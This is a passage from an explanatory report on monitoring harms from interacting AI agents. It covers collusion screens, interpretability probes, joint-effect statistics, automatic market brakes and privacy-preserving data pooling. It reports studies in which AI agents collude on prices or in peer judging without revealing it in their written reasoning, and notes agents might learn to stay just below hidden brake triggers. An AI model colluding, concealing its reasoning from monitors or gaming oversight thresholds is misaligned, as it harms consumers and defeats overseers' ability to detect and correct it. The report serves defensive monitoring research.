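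Some evidence suggests that agents running on the same model will act alike. When Allouah and colleagues offered three models the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the top row of the page instead of the bottom row. If many customers had used that model, sales would have shifted suddenly even though no product had changed. A monitor could recognise the cause if it had the model and version labels that incident reports need. However, Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects.

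A monitor can detect slow changes by comparing current behaviour with a fixed description of normal behaviour. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose an indicator that is 1 when the two match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. In a simulation they built for the purpose, a monitor of this kind gave earlier warning than one that waited for a prohibited outcome. The alarm threshold has to be set with care, because the indicator can stay high even after a large change. If the share of agents switching supplier in a month rose from a normal 5% to 40%, the indicator would fall only to 0.86. The monitor would fail if the operator kept updating "normal" to match recent behaviour, because a slow decline would then always look normal.

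### Screens for collusion

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test for whether prices are higher than competition would produce can miss a profitable arrangement between bidders. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between €0 and €100, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller gets an average of €67 if they bid independently, but €50 if they always bid the same amount as each other.

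Each bidder's own record looks the same whether the two bidders coordinate or bid honestly, so a test that examines one bidder at a time will flag the coordinated pair no more often than honest bidders, however much data it uses. The proof assumes that whatever links the two bids changes at random from one auction to the next. If the link persisted, it could leave a pattern in a single bidder's record.

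Bids can be correlated without any agreement between the bidders. Xu and colleagues ran 20 models in simulated auctions, each under three sets of instructions. After they removed the effect of everything an auditor could observe, the bids of two copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models. The correlation between copies was weak and varied between developers, but it suggests that two competitors could bid alike because they bought the same model.

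Comparing bidders in pairs can reveal such links, but honest bidders are linked too. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in an auction on the Ethereum blockchain, where companies compete to assemble each new block of transactions. Even after removing pairs known to share an operator, they had to set the threshold at a correlation of 0.81 to keep false alarms at 5%. Removing pairs with suspiciously similar bid times lowered the threshold to 0.50. More data did not help, because honest bidders' bids really were correlated. These bidders don't use language models, but a link of 0.053 would be too small to detect in a market like this one.

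The screen was better at finding bidders with the same operator. At a threshold of 0.80, it found 95.8% of the pairs known to share an operator and flagged 5.4% of the other pairs, but there were only 24 known pairs, from six operators. Running several bidding accounts is lawful, and the screen can't distinguish it from a conspiracy. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count how many independent bidders a market has. In their data, grouping 40 bidding identities under 23 operators made a standard measure of market concentration about three and a half times as high.

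Reading what agents write may not be enough to detect collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) includes a test in which agents judged each other's work. At least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds, but a language model that checked the agents' written explanations found reasoning about collusion in only two of those 229. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Ren and colleagues found that the pricing model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

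Some researchers instead use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Published probes had separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) points out that every colluder in those tests had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. Their version of one published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers, so it was mostly detecting the instruction.

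Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on agents that had identical instructions and chose freely whether to collude. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 45% of attempts before the agents voted, while the best method based on the agents' public positions caught 5%. In a large market, most of the probe's alarms would still be false. To use invented figures, if a monitor checked a million groups a day and 100 were colluding, about one alarm in 220 would be real. Using the probe on separately deployed agents would also require competing companies to let the monitor inspect their models.

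### Testing whether two agents jointly predict a harm

Information theory offers a more general test for joint effects, which doesn't require the analyst to know what form the interaction takes. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent exchange a delivery date written as 4/5. Some agents put the day first and others the month, and the parcel comes on the wrong day whenever the two agents use different formats. The table shows 400 invented orders.

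| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Orders | Wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day first | Day first | 100 | 0 |
| Day first | Month first | 100 | 100 |
| Month first | Day first | 100 | 100 |
| Month first | Month first | 100 | 0 |

Half of all the orders go wrong, so the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Learning the buyer's format doesn't help, because half of the day-first orders go wrong and so do half of the month-first ones. That format therefore carries zero bits of information about the outcome, and the same is true of the seller's format. Both formats together determine the outcome completely and carry one bit. The joint effect is:

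information from both − information from the buyer's − information from the seller's = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit

An investigator who compared buyers' agents with each other, and then sellers' agents with each other, would find no difference in either group.

Real effects are much less clear-cut. If 10% of orders go wrong when the formats match and 30% when they differ, the joint effect is only 0.047 bits, even though the risk has tripled. In a sample of 40 orders, chance alone would make two formats with no effect appear to carry about 0.054 bits on average, compared with 0.0005 bits in a sample of 4,000.

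*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) deals with this upward bias partly by shuffling the data. For the delivery dates, an analyst could randomly reassign the sellers' formats to orders, recalculate the joint effect, and repeat this thousands of times. A real effect should be larger than almost all the shuffled results.

Simple subtraction can also hide an effect when two agents carry the same information. If both copy one price feed that fully determines the outcome, each carries one bit and the pair still carries only one, so subtracting each agent's information from the pair's gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Agents that share a model or a data source are likely to carry overlapping information.

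A joint effect isn't necessarily harmful. In Riedl's experiments, groups of ten agents each guessed a number, without communicating, until their guesses added up to a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacted identically, the total would swing back and forth, so the agents had to behave differently from each other to succeed. Riedl found joint effects even in groups with little useful coordination, but agents differed in ways directed at the goal only in groups told to think about what the others might do. An unusual joint pattern may just be good teamwork, so a safety monitor should measure joint effects on a specific harm, such as a wrong delivery date.

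### Automatic brakes

Some interactions happen too fast for anyone to review an alarm. According to the official investigation of the Flash Crash, on 6 May 2010 an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The investigation's account is disputed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market.

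At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause worked partly because a single exchange handled all trading in that contract. Individual shares traded on many exchanges, and some continued to collapse, with a few selling for one cent. The market-wide halt did not trigger, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and the index had fallen about 9%. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

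US regulators responded by lowering the threshold for the first market-wide trading halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and adding price limits for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, those limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, which made the funds harder to price. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the scheme. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt.

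*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes similar brakes for markets of AI agents. A sudden rise in transactions between agents might trigger higher fees or a limit on how often certain agents can act, and, as a last step, a full pause. It also recommends hiding the exact triggers, since agents might learn to stay just below them. Secrecy could also discourage a rush of transactions before a pause, but companies couldn't check that the marketplace applied the rule fairly. To address this, an independent auditor could hold the thresholds.

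In the energy market, a brake might delay further switches once the number in an hour exceeded a limit. A false alarm would leave some customers on a more expensive tariff for a day, which is tolerable. But if only one comparison site applied the brake, agents could move to another. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted them all. Brakes also do nothing about slow harms, such as the rise in German petrol margins.

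### Combining data without sharing logs

Drug regulators have already moved some of their monitoring from voluntary reports to routine records. The painkiller rofecoxib, which its maker withdrew in 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are so common among older patients that a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. In 2007, the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for monitoring drugs through health records. The FDA fully launched the system, called Sentinel, in 2016 after a pilot.

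Insurers and health-care organisations in the FDA's Sentinel system convert their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. Each organisation runs the same program, sent by the FDA, and returns mainly summary results. Unlike reports, these records include patients who came to no harm, so the FDA can calculate risks per patient. But insurance records show only what someone billed for, so they usually leave out medicines that patients buy without a prescription.

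Marketplaces could answer a similar query about the shopping agent and the seller's agent by reporting how many orders involved neither, one or both, and how many orders in each group were duplicates. These counts would provide the exposure and the risks per order that the additive baseline requires, without revealing any customer's order.

Companies may not want to reveal even their totals. Cryptographers can add up private numbers by using random masks that cancel out. Suppose three operators count 120, 45 and 300 sudden switches. The first and second secretly agree on the number 700, the first and third on 250, and the second and third on 90. In each pair, one operator adds the agreed number to its count and the other subtracts it:

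- The first sends 120 + 700 + 250 = 1,070.
- The second sends 45 − 700 + 90 = −565.
- The third sends 300 − 250 − 90 = −40.

The three numbers add up to 465, the true total, but none reveals the count behind it. But if two operators shared their counts, they could work out the third's by subtraction. The method also can't detect an operator that lies about its count, and an investigator who sees only the total can't trace the cause. Some systems also add random noise to results to protect individuals. An error of ten hardly matters in a total of 10,000, but it would hide four missed medical appointments.

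For interaction harms, the most serious loss is the link between the two sides of a transaction. In the delivery-date example, suppose one operator counts orders by the buyer's date format, and the other counts them by the seller's. Both sets of counts could be correct without showing whether the formats differed on the orders that went wrong. To find that out, the operators have to match their records order by order before counting. Cryptographic matching can do this without exposing the rest of the logs, but only if both sides recorded the same reference number.

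### Using reports and live monitoring together

The FDA has used records as a check on a signal from reports, which was useful even though the first answer was incomplete. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding on a new drug than on warfarin, the older alternative, which was well known to cause it. In 2012, the FDA compared new users of the two drugs in Sentinel's pilot system and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. That comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients, but a later FDA study of older Americans did. It found that serious bleeding with dabigatran was about 28% more common in the gut but about two-thirds less common in the brain.

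The next table suggests how reports and live monitoring could check each other for AI.

| Harm | Likely to appear first in | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed medical appointment | Reports | Search both agents' logs for the same mistake in cases that nobody reported |
| Duplicate orders | Either | Compare complaints with payment records |
| Mass switching between energy suppliers | Live monitoring | See whether customers report higher bills or failed switches |
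| Prices that creep upwards | Live monitoring | Compare similar markets with and without the software, since complaints are unlikely |
| A harm that nobody thought to measure | Reports | Add a measure for it and search earlier records |

Reports are best for detecting harms that a person can recognise, particularly strange or serious ones, because a monitor can detect only what somebody designed it to measure. Live monitoring is better for detecting small losses spread over many people and changes that are very fast or very slow.

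Reports are also useful for testing the monitor. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of a real case of collusion between AI agents, found that every unexplained zero in its results came from a bug in its own software. A monitoring body could check for similar bugs by running confirmed cases from reports through its monitor. If the monitor doesn't flag them, the absence of other alerts is weak evidence that no harm is occurring.
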